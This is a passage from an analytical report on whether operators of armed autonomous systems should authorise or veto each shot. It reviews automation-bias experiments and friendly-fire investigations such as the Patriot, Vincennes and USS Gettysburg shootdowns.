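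The human share measures how much influence the operator has, but not whether that influence is good, as the earlier figures illustrate. Suppose the controller examines 10,000 vehicles and proposes the same 1,000 shots, which the operator can only approve or refuse. If the operator catches 80% of the 20 wrong shots and mistakenly rejects 5% of the proper ones, the aircraft releases 935 missiles. The human share is only about 8%, even though the operator has prevented 16 wrong releases. An operator who tossed a coin for each request would score about 35%, while letting through ten wrong shots and blocking 490 proper ones.

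A very low score can still be a useful warning that the operator is adding nothing. Even that score may overstate the operator's contribution, because Douer and Meyer assume that operator and machine draw on unrelated information. The operator watching the road, however, sees only what the aircraft's own camera sends.

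## Experiments on people who approve or veto machine decisions

The calculation for 1,000 proposed shots used invented figures, 80% and 30%, for how often an operator spots a wrong target. Experiments can measure this rate, although the participants are often students or other civilians and the tasks are much simpler than a real attack.

An operator can miss a machine's error for four reasons. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Vigilance, or sustained attention, can fade when errors are rare. Time pressure cuts checking short, and a heavy workload divides the operator's attention.

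### Giving up a correct answer

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would abandon their own judgement of a target when a robot disagreed. In each of 12 trials of a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

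After participants answered, the robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants did not know its replies were random, but the robot had told them it could make mistakes. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that errors could kill children.

| Result | 135 people in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
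| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers repeated when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Guessing would have been right half the time, so random disagreement removed most of the benefit the laboratory participants got from what they had seen, and left the online participants less accurate than chance.

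The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when a humanoid robot disagreed, and 65.1% when a plain machine showed its answer in a text box. A label on an operator's screen may therefore be almost as persuasive as a talking robot. Participants' confidence mattered more. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who gave way. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which would offer some protection against firing on the wrong target.

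On these figures, an operator who at first recognises 72.1% of wrong targets, but defers to the machine in 58.3% of those cases, would stop roughly 30% of them (0.721 × 0.417). The true figure for the laboratory group was probably slightly higher, because participants reversed correct answers less often than wrong ones. It is still close to the pessimistic case in the 1,000-shot model, and far from the ideal operator whom Douer and Meyer simulated when they measured the human share of a decision.

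The estimate may not apply to trained crews. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble military target identification. The task tested memory, caused little stress and gave participants no feedback that could show them the robot was useless.

### Cadets and aircraft silhouettes

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested future officers on a task with evidence that they could check. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each was friendly or hostile. A guide listed three features to check: wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After answering, the cadets usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. Half of the advisers were described as extensively tested, and half as still undergoing testing.

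The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger from an experiment Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Kahn and colleagues separately analysed the easier pictures, which contained enough information to expose wrong advice. Using a statistical model, they estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong, the chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). The cadets' figure is based on only 20 errors.

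This is encouraging, but the 8.3% leaves out anyone who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no need to switch. An operator in that position would also approve the wrong target, so 8.3% is not the share of wrong targets that a cadet would approve. Such shared mistakes are probably common, since the cadets got only 77% of the practice pictures right, with no time limit and nothing hidden.

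The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and civilians in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, an excessive distrust of machines. But the cadets' percentage is based on 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if every easy trial with AI advice counted (236 cadets × 5 easy pictures × 4/9). It therefore appears to include cadets who were right from the start and had nothing to change, so it can't be used to estimate how often operators would refuse proper targets.

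It is also unclear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches them to work with AI, but they were already better at the task, with 77% correct during practice compared with 52% for the civilians. The statistical model adjusted for this difference, but people were not randomly assigned to military training, and the two surveys took place three years apart. Fewer than half of the cadets the researchers contacted completed the survey, and none was yet a serving officer.

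A short course on AI could conceivably make an operator more trusting until further training corrects this. According to Kahn and colleagues, the results of the larger experiment resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

The gap between the cadets and Holbrook's participants is large, even though the two studies count errors differently. This is probably partly because the cadets could match a wing against a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. Even a well-trained operator watching blurred video, with a label supplied by the controller, may be closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets.

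### Recommendations that leave something out

A machine can also mislead people before they form their own view. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain asked 64 engineering students to redirect a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight to a newly discovered target. The students worked from a printed table of missiles and the time left to redirect each one. They did the task once with symbols that ranked three suitable missiles and once without. For half the students, the ranking algorithm's recommendation was wrong because of intelligence it could not take into account.

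The ranking made decisions faster. It did not significantly change overall accuracy, but students chose correctly less often when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). The experiment compared a recommendation with no recommendation and did not test a veto. The students were choosing a missile, not identifying a target, but the same problem can arise with an armed aircraft. An operator who has heard on the radio that a launcher's crew has surrendered may still follow the recommendation of a controller that lacks this information.

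People do not always catch a machine's error when they have access to evidence that contradicts it. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people monitored gauges while doing a tracking task. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed incorrect computer instructions that they could have checked against other, contradictory indications.

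People may also overestimate their own independence. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical military decisions, reports that participants often questioned the robot's moral judgement, and none mentioned following it blindly. People who doubt a machine's moral judgement may still trust it to recognise a vehicle. People's explanations of their choices are also weaker evidence than a measured change in their answers.

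### Approval and veto with four drones

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell directly compared having a person fire with giving a person a veto. Twelve people, including students and military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air-defence targets. Three people used each of the four versions of the software.

| Version | Display | Who arms and fires |
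|---|---|---|
| Manual | Table of text | The operator |
| Passive | Graphical timeline | The operator |
| Active | Timeline with warnings of busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule | The operator |
| Super-active | Graphical timeline | The computer, after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to veto |

Each person completed a calmer session with seven unexpected events and a busier one with 13. Sometimes a chat message cancelled a target already in the plan, and destroying that target anyway counted as a wrong release.

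The participants destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier sessions. The busier sessions nominally had 36 opportunities for this error and the calmer ones had 24, so the error rates were about 19% and 4%. The actual number of opportunities varied, because a drone first had to reach the cancelled target.

Cummings and Mitchell concluded that the veto group showed signs of automation bias, but the full report on the experiment gives this less support. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, found that wrong releases depended significantly on workload (p = 0.034) but not on the software version (p = 0.878). They ranked the manual and veto versions joint worst, although the report's summary mentions the problem only for the veto version.

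The fairest comparison is between the passive and veto versions, because both used the same timeline. The veto group made more errors, but with only three people in each group, this could easily be chance. The experiment provides fairly good evidence that busy operators release weapons at more wrong targets, but very little about whether a veto makes this worse.

The veto group understood current events better than the others, probably because they had fewer actions to perform, but they were no better at anticipating what would happen next. They also took as long as the manual group to answer questions in the chat window, a sign that they had no more spare attention than the manual group. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the veto group had to work harder to keep track of actions they were not carrying out themselves.

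Earlier experiments by Ruff and colleagues also compared approval with a veto, using up to four simulated drones. Cummings and Mitchell report that approval gave the best performance and awareness in one study and that the next found no difference. Direct comparisons therefore do not show which arrangement helps people notice more errors. The case for authorisation depends more on what happens when nobody notices an error.

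### Rare errors, short deadlines and busy operators

An accurate controller can make its operator worse at catching the errors that remain. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

If 2% of the aircraft's proposals are wrong and the operator receives ten a shift, a wrong one will arrive about once every five shifts. Holbrook's robot disagreed with participants in half of the trials, which gave them far more reason to suspect it. Detection rates in short experiments may therefore be higher than those of operators who have seen only correct proposals for days.

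Slow operations can have a similar effect. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, cites research linking boredom and lack of engagement to mind wandering and failures to notice things. Devitt suggests that a vehicle's log could compress long uneventful periods and draw attention to changes. The operator would then have less to watch, but would depend on the machine to identify what matters.

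The experiments provide less evidence about time pressure. Cadets had either seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft, but the difficulty of the pictures also varied, so the two effects are hard to separate. Holbrook's participants could look at the returning image for as long as they liked and still deferred to the robot in most cases. More time is therefore not enough if the operator has nothing to check. Too little time can still make a veto useless, and Cummings notes that US Patriot missile crews had only ten seconds to use theirs.

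Workload had the clearest effect in the four-drone experiment. One overloaded participant focused on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, missed six targets and left a drone circling for nearly five minutes before noticing that it had stopped following the plan.

Mitchell and colleagues attribute 63% of waiting time in the calmer sessions and 72% in the busier ones to lost awareness, when a drone needed attention but its operator did not realise it. These lapses were less common than other delays but lasted much longer on average. Faster controls would do little to reduce them, and a veto does not remove them. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* estimates that they reduce the number of drones one person can handle by 36%, even when the automation acts unless the operator objects.

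For the armed aircraft, the four mechanisms would have different effects under authorisation and a veto.

| Mechanism | Authorisation | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The operator approves a wrong target | The operator sees the wrong target and lets the shot proceed |
| Loss of vigilance | The operator approves out of habit, or fails to answer and the aircraft holds fire | The operator fails to look and the aircraft fires |
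| Time pressure | The operator approves in haste, or the opportunity passes | The veto arrives too late |
| Heavy workload | Requests queue, and the operator approves late or in haste | The operator is busy elsewhere and the aircraft fires |

Automation bias weakens approval and veto about equally, because in both cases the operator has looked at the target and accepted the machine's output. The other mechanisms also affect both, but they are more dangerous under a veto, because the aircraft fires unless the operator stops it.

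Authorisation also burdens the operator with approving every proper shot, whereas a veto requires action only when something is wrong. This matters little if the aircraft sends three requests a day. If it sends dozens an hour, the operator may start approving them by reflex, and authorisation then loses most of its advantage.

### Making operators justify their decisions

Accountability is the remedy with the most direct support. Cummings describes a flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results followed fewer wrong instructions, missed fewer problems that the automation had not reported, and performed better overall. The experiment did not test decisions about attacks.

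A weapon's designers could apply the idea by asking the operator to record which visible features identify the target. The record would have to be brief, and somebody would have to review a sample of the records, or operators would soon enter the same phrase every time.

Adding more people to a decision may reduce accountability. Cummings cites research on "social loafing", in which people take less responsibility for a task when they share it, and suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision. A second approver could therefore add less protection than expected if each relies on the other. Having each identify the target before seeing the other's answer should reduce this problem.

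### Raw data and independent identification

Designers can also withhold the recommendation and show only the underlying data. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots given accurate computer advice did better than pilots given none, but those given wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that displays should present information rather than recommend actions, unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

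Withholding advice therefore prevents the errors that bad advice causes, but loses the benefits of good advice. It also slows decisions, as it did in the Tomahawk experiment. Cummings and Guerlain accepted slower decisions for the next prototype, in which the computer would find the missiles that could reach the target but would not rank them. Displaying raw data next to a recommendation is a weaker measure, as shown by the 39 people who ignored contradictory indications.

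A compromise is to let operators identify the target before they see the machine's answer. Both Holbrook's participants and the cadets did this, but neither experiment included a group that saw the machine's answer first, so neither shows how much the order helped. Holbrook's results show that an independent first answer is not enough if people can easily abandon it.

The system could instead hold fire whenever the operator's first answer differs from the controller's. At the laboratory participants' initial accuracy of 72.1%, this rule would stop about 72% of wrong targets, compared with roughly 30% if participants could change their answers. It would also block about 28% of correct targets, compared with about 12%. These are illustrative calculations from a memory task, but the trade-off would arise with any operator who sometimes misidentifies a launcher. A sensible version would let the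 operator resolve a disagreement only with new evidence, such as a second camera angle.

Designers could also require a period of deliberation, or show the machine's answer only on request. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced excessive trust in AI among people planning healthy meals. This improved their judgement, but the task involved no weapons or deadline.

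### Showing uncertainty

Information about a machine's reliability changes how much people rely on it. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when their adviser had reportedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when testing was reportedly unfinished. The matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

This suggests that trained people pay attention to how advice is described, which is useful if the description is true. A false assurance that the classifier is well tested might mislead a trained operator more than an untrained one. The result does not show that cadets caught more errors, because the advice was right or wrong at random, however it was described.

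The four-drone experiment shows what can happen when a display leaves out uncertainty. The active version highlighted busy periods that the computer predicted. Predictions for the next five minutes were very likely to come true and those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less certain, but the display showed both in the same way. Under high workload, operators treated them as equally likely and spent so much effort rearranging distant events that this group performed worst. Showing the uncertainty might have prevented this, but the experiment did not test a display that did so.

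Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that measures encouraging people to verify the machine's output work best. Explanations of the machine's reasoning are not a reliable substitute, because those that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

### Planted errors and training

If operators become less vigilant because errors are rare, supervisors could add false proposals to the queue. Lyell and Coiera's finding about variable accuracy gives some reason to expect this to help, but it concerns automation that was itself unreliable, so it does not establish that planted errors would help operators detect real ones.

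Planted errors would in any case make it faster to measure an operator's detection rate. If 2% of proposals are wrong, an operator would review about 2,500 real proposals before seeing 50 errors. A supervisor could plant 50 much sooner. If the operator caught 40, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The weapon would need an interlock that blocks release for every planted target, and the tests would take up some of the operator's time.

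The evidence on training is mixed. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from training but cannot prove one. Cummings cites one study in which training reduced automation bias and another with conflicting results. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds that a system's interface can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Training operators is therefore a poor reason to leave a misleading display unchanged.

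### Limits on systems per operator

The seven wrong releases in busy sessions, against one in calm sessions, are the best evidence here for limiting an operator's workload. Because the experiment varied the number of unexpected events and gave every participant four drones, it supports a limit on simultaneous demands more directly than a limit on the number of aircraft. An operator may be able to watch ten aircraft over an empty desert but struggle with two over a busy road.

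Developers often quote much larger numbers. *GURU* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, cites field studies for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots, but that person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Supervising a group is also much easier than checking the identity of every target it proposes.

A fixed maximum may not account for sudden changes in swarm size either. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watch a swarm for seven seconds and report the colour of a drone that disappears. The hypothesis is that accuracy and workload depend partly on the size of the previous swarm. If so, an operator who takes over six aircraft from a colleague might need time to adjust before approving any attacks.

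Some developers have not yet tested how well operators check their systems' work. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes software that turns one sentence from an operator into routes for up to five reconnaissance drones. The operator then only has to check the routes before the mission and the reported images afterwards, though a single mission can produce dozens of images. The developers ran their trials without human participants. They say a user study should first examine whether operators catch errors, and at what workload. For an armed version, that would have to be known before anyone set the number of aircraft per operator.

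## Accident reports from air defence and ground combat

Unlike experiments, accident investigations show how trained crews behaved when their mistakes could kill people. A single case in which a crew approved a shot at the wrong target refutes the claim that a human command always prevents wrong-target release. Investigations are much less useful for estimating how often the command works, because hardly anyone investigates a shot that an operator refused.

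### The Tornado: a shot the crew approved

Patriot is a US Army system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, describes Patriot's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode it cannot fire until an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

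Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait as it returned from a mission in Iraq. The pilot and navigator died. According to CNAS, the battery was in semi-automatic mode and its operator authorised the shot.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot battery's computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. The battery queried the aircraft with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), equipment that sends a coded signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they thought was self-defence.

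The RAF's board of inquiry found several contributing causes, including these:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were much broader than the Iraqi threat required.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had no codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
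- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, but the word here means isolation from headquarters and has nothing to do with automatic firing.

The crew could have prevented the accident by waiting, because the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the procedures and rules of engagement.

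The IFF query was also a weaker check than it seemed, because the computer already used a missing reply as one of its signs of a hostile missile. A crew that took the silence as confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice, and one broken transponder could lead both the computer and the crew into the same error.

The board made 12 recommendations, including research into IFF failures and closer coordination of airspace use. The head of RAF Strike Command added an IFF check for every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. The published recommendations are meant to give the person who approves the shot better evidence, and none adds another approval before firing. That is sensible because the approval step already existed.

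### The F/A-18: an order to get ready

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley explains that they kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until somebody returned it to "ready".

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to radar interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the ballistic missile with its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

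A human sent only the arming message of the two-message rule, and the software made the decision to fire. A separate fire command for that track would have given the director the second look that commanders wanted.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account from an official summary, in which US Central Command concluded that two batteries and their command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Their reports seemed to corroborate one another, which made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. On this account, the shootdown was a second case of people approving a wrong target.

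The two versions may describe the same order, because an instruction to make the launchers ready was in effect an instruction to fire. The public evidence is not enough to establish which mode the weapon was in, but Hawley's version is probably more reliable on this point because it is more specific and his team read documents from the official inquiries.

These accounts also don't include how many seconds the director had. The director could have withheld the order, and Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the missile because it found there was enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

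The Air Force, which controls Patriot units' operations, then barred them from firing without its specific approval for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this in effect removed Patriot from combat, because there is often too little time to get such approval when a ballistic missile is on its way. No more missiles came, so it is unknown what harm the rule would have done.

### Why an accurate system made so many wrong shots

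The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's record in the war. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. They also engaged two friendly aircraft, which made up 18% of the 11 engagements.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft about once in every 20,500. It was extremely accurate by that measure, but friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even very rare errors made up a large share of the shots. If Iraq had fired only two missiles at these areas and Patriot had made the same errors, half of its engagements would have been wrong. Crews need to know what share of their engagements are likely to be wrong, and a general assurance that the system is reliable can badly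 mislead them about it.

The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's "largely automatic" operation suited heavy missile attacks better than crowded skies. It recommended more operator control, repairs to IFF, and better sharing of information between air-defence systems. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) similarly recommended that soldiers make the final decision to fire, and that the Army train them much better. The Army's inquiry criticised "rote drills" and said that the training standard for crews was too limited for such a lethal system.

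These recommendations depend on each other. The operator who approved the Tornado shot already had control, so more control would not have helped without better information or more reason to doubt the machine. According to Hawley's 2017 account, the Army added friendly-fire scenarios to its courses but did not make training substantially longer, and crews still made similar mistakes when tests departed from the script.

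### Automatic fire at phantom targets

Patriot's record in the 1991 Gulf War gives some idea of what can happen when no human has to approve firing. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* explains that in the first days of the air war, computers controlled the batteries' responses, with no role for soldiers in decisions to fire. The radars could pick up stray signals from behind, and faulty software treated signals from friendly aircraft, airport radars and other equipment as incoming missiles.

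The Department of Defense counted 20 false targets, none of them after 23 January. Patriots fired at only some of them, launching 22 or 24 missiles, depending on the report. This is the closest case in this section to the repeated failure that Scharre describes in his damage-limiting argument.

Crews then switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire. Engineers also corrected the software and fitted makeshift covers to the backs of the radars. The false engagements stopped, but it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the operators.

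### Iran Air 655: correct data, misread

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The captain authorised the launch, and the ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracking with weapons control, did not fire by itself.

The machine's data were largely correct. They showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. The crew had wrongly linked the aircraft with a military code, and it did not answer their radio warnings. They believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and some reported that it was descending towards the ship.

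USS Vincennes fired about seven minutes after Iran Air Flight 655 took off. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to shoot. He could have held fire, and his officers could have persuaded him to by checking the aircraft's altitude again. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

In August 1988, the Secretary of Defense approved the findings of the *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Department of Defense, 1988). Its reviewers called for more attention to the effects of stress and for displays that made vital information easier to see, including whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

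The Vincennes shootdown is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a human command is a reliable barrier, because the command was required, a senior officer gave it and the correct information was on board. But the crew was not solely to blame. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. It also cites the 2017 collision between the destroyer John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software.

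### USS Gettysburg: two shots in about a minute

Another Aegis cruiser made a similar mistake on the night of 21–22 December 2024. USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the carrier group. The cruiser fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

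The crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. Link 16, the network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship's IFF was faulty and that the sailors on watch did not know. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

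According to published accounts, the captain decided to fire the shots, and nothing in those accounts indicates automatic firing. Investigators judged his decision wrong given everything he could have known, and said his team had been unable to help him regain an accurate understanding of the situation.

The two launches were about a minute apart. The crew of the second jet saw the first missile explode before the ship fired at them, but the cruiser's crew apparently did not know what they had hit. A legal officer with the strike group noticed friendly symbols on a supposed missile track, and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". The battle watch captain could have ordered a halt but did not do so for almost five minutes. Approving each shot separately did not prevent the second, because nobody used the time between them to correct the first mistake.

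The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire. A person may have stopped a wrong shot, but the published accounts do not explain why the ship held fire.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists insufficient joint training, weak backup on the cruiser Gettysburg and poor cohesion across the group as contributing factors. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group. TWZ reports that the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems and started 15 training initiatives. The Navy also relieved the captain.

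The IFF fault also affected other ships. More than 30 US surface warships took part in the wider campaign, but this is the only shootdown of a friendly aircraft that the investigation describes. That fits Scharre's view that different crews are unlikely to respond to the same fault in the same way, although the other ships may not have faced the same combination of failures.

### Friendly-fire cases since 2024

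The Truman lost two more Super Hornets in 2025, but neither loss involved a weapon. Fleet Forces Command attributes one mainly to a brake failure during evasive manoeuvres and the other to a broken arresting wire.

The mistaken shootdown of a jet in Kuwait in 2026, which killed nobody, may prove more relevant. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* discusses the incident, but no official findings about the weapon's mode or what the crew believed appear to be public. Until investigators publish them, the link to AI is speculation, and the case is not evidence for or against human authorisation.

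### Lohatla: a gun that nobody told to fire

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon GDF-005 anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 14 during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The gun, a twin-barrelled 35 mm weapon that can work with a fire-control computer, swung away from its intended line of fire and shot at soldiers nearby. Nobody is known to have chosen them as a target or commanded the burst, which apparently ended before anyone could intervene.

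The cause remains disputed. Early press reports suggested a possible software fault, while South African officials later blamed a mechanical failure. Accounts also differ on whether the gun was under manual or automatic control. There is no sign that the gun identified or selected anyone, so the evidence does not support popular descriptions of a robot that turned on its crew.

Whichever explanation is correct, the gun fired where no operator intended, so requiring a command before each engagement would not have been enough. Physical stops that keep the barrels from pointing at neighbouring troops, and a power cut-off that works independently of the gun's controls, would protect better. The public accounts do not include detailed technical recommendations from the inquiry.

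### An authorised mistake on the ground

Ray Ramos describes a decision to fire in which machines played no part. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight that would last 27. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet.

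In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) concludes that people should still make lethal decisions in close ground combat. Soldiers must infer intent from context, and Ramos argues that AI can compute probabilities but cannot judge what a child crouching by a road is doing. Ramos would welcome AI that combined sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions, and thinks it might have changed the outcome in 2009.

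The story supports the other side at least as well. An experienced leader with elite troops used human judgement and still got it wrong. Several sources agreed, as they did before the F/A-18 was shot down, and in both cases the agreement made people confident in a false conclusion. Ramos's case for human judgement therefore depends on the claim that machines would do worse in such places, which one firefight without a machine cannot test. The firefight does support the more modest proposal to have software look for contradictions before a person decides.

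Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered settings, such as open ocean and structured airspace. The air-defence cases suggest that this distinction is too simple. Hawley describes the airspace that Patriot defends as cluttered and ambiguous, and the Gettysburg's crew could not tell a returning tanker jet from a cruise missile over the sea.

### What failed in each case

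The causes fall into five groups. Identification fails when the machine or crew mistakes one thing for another. Communication fails when information does not reach the person who needs it. Mode control fails when people misunderstand what the weapon will do by itself, or leave it in an unsuitable mode. Hardware failures include faulty transponders, radars and gun mechanisms. Authorisation fails when a person with the power to refuse approves a wrong shot despite having access to evidence against it.

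| Case | Main failure | Contributing failures | Did a person command the shot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Authorisation | Identification, communication | Yes |
| Patriots at false targets, 1991 | Identification | Hardware, mode control | No |
| Tornado, 2003 | Identification | Hardware, communication | Yes |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Mode control, on Hawley's account | Identification, communication | Disputed |
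| Lohatla, 2007 | Hardware, on the official account | Possibly mode control | Apparently not |
| Rangers in Khowst, 2009 | Identification | Unclear | Yes |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Authorisation | Identification, communication, hardware | Yes |

This sorting involves some judgement. The crew in the Tornado case also approved a wrong shot, but they had followed their rules and had little evidence against the machine's classification, so the main failure came earlier. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg had better information available, and the investigators or their reviewers criticised how people used it.

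Every case except Lohatla involved mistaken identity, and in four of the seven cases a person clearly commanded the shot. Requiring a command would have helped most in 1991, when operators had no say in the firing, and probably in the F/A-18 case if the command had applied to only one track. In the other cases, the crews needed an independent source of information more than another chance to authorise the shot.

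None of these accidents is known to have involved hacking or deliberate deception by an enemy, although UNIDIR lists both as possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons. The accidents are therefore poor evidence of how operators would cope with an enemy trying to make them fire at the wrong target.

### Out-of-range releases

There is very little public evidence on weapons fired out of range. None of these investigations describes a weapon fired at the right target from too far away. Lohatla comes closest, because the gun fired outside its safe firing arc, but it also had no proper target. The Gettysburg's second missile missed a jet that the ship should never have attacked, and the published accounts do not attribute the miss to range.

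Out-of-range missile releases may go unreported, so their absence from accident reports does not show that they are rare. Shooting down a friendly aircraft leaves wreckage, casualties and witnesses who want an explanation, but a missile that falls short may land in the sea or an empty field, and its crew may record only a miss. Accident reports are therefore not evidence for or against a range interlock, and the case for one has to rest on the hazard analysis and firing trials.

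### The accidents that nobody investigates

Accident reports alone can mislead readers about how well human authorisation works. In the first case of the earlier model of 1,000 proposed shots, authorisation stopped 16 wrong shots and let four through. Investigators would write four reports, each describing a human who approved a wrong target. Someone who read only those reports might conclude that human approval never works, although it had prevented four-fifths of the accidents.

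Some averted accidents do become known. CNAS describes how, in September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported the launch of five American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Petrov was deciding what to report and had no weapon to release, but his reasoning shows how a person can catch a machine's error by using knowledge that the machine does not take into account.

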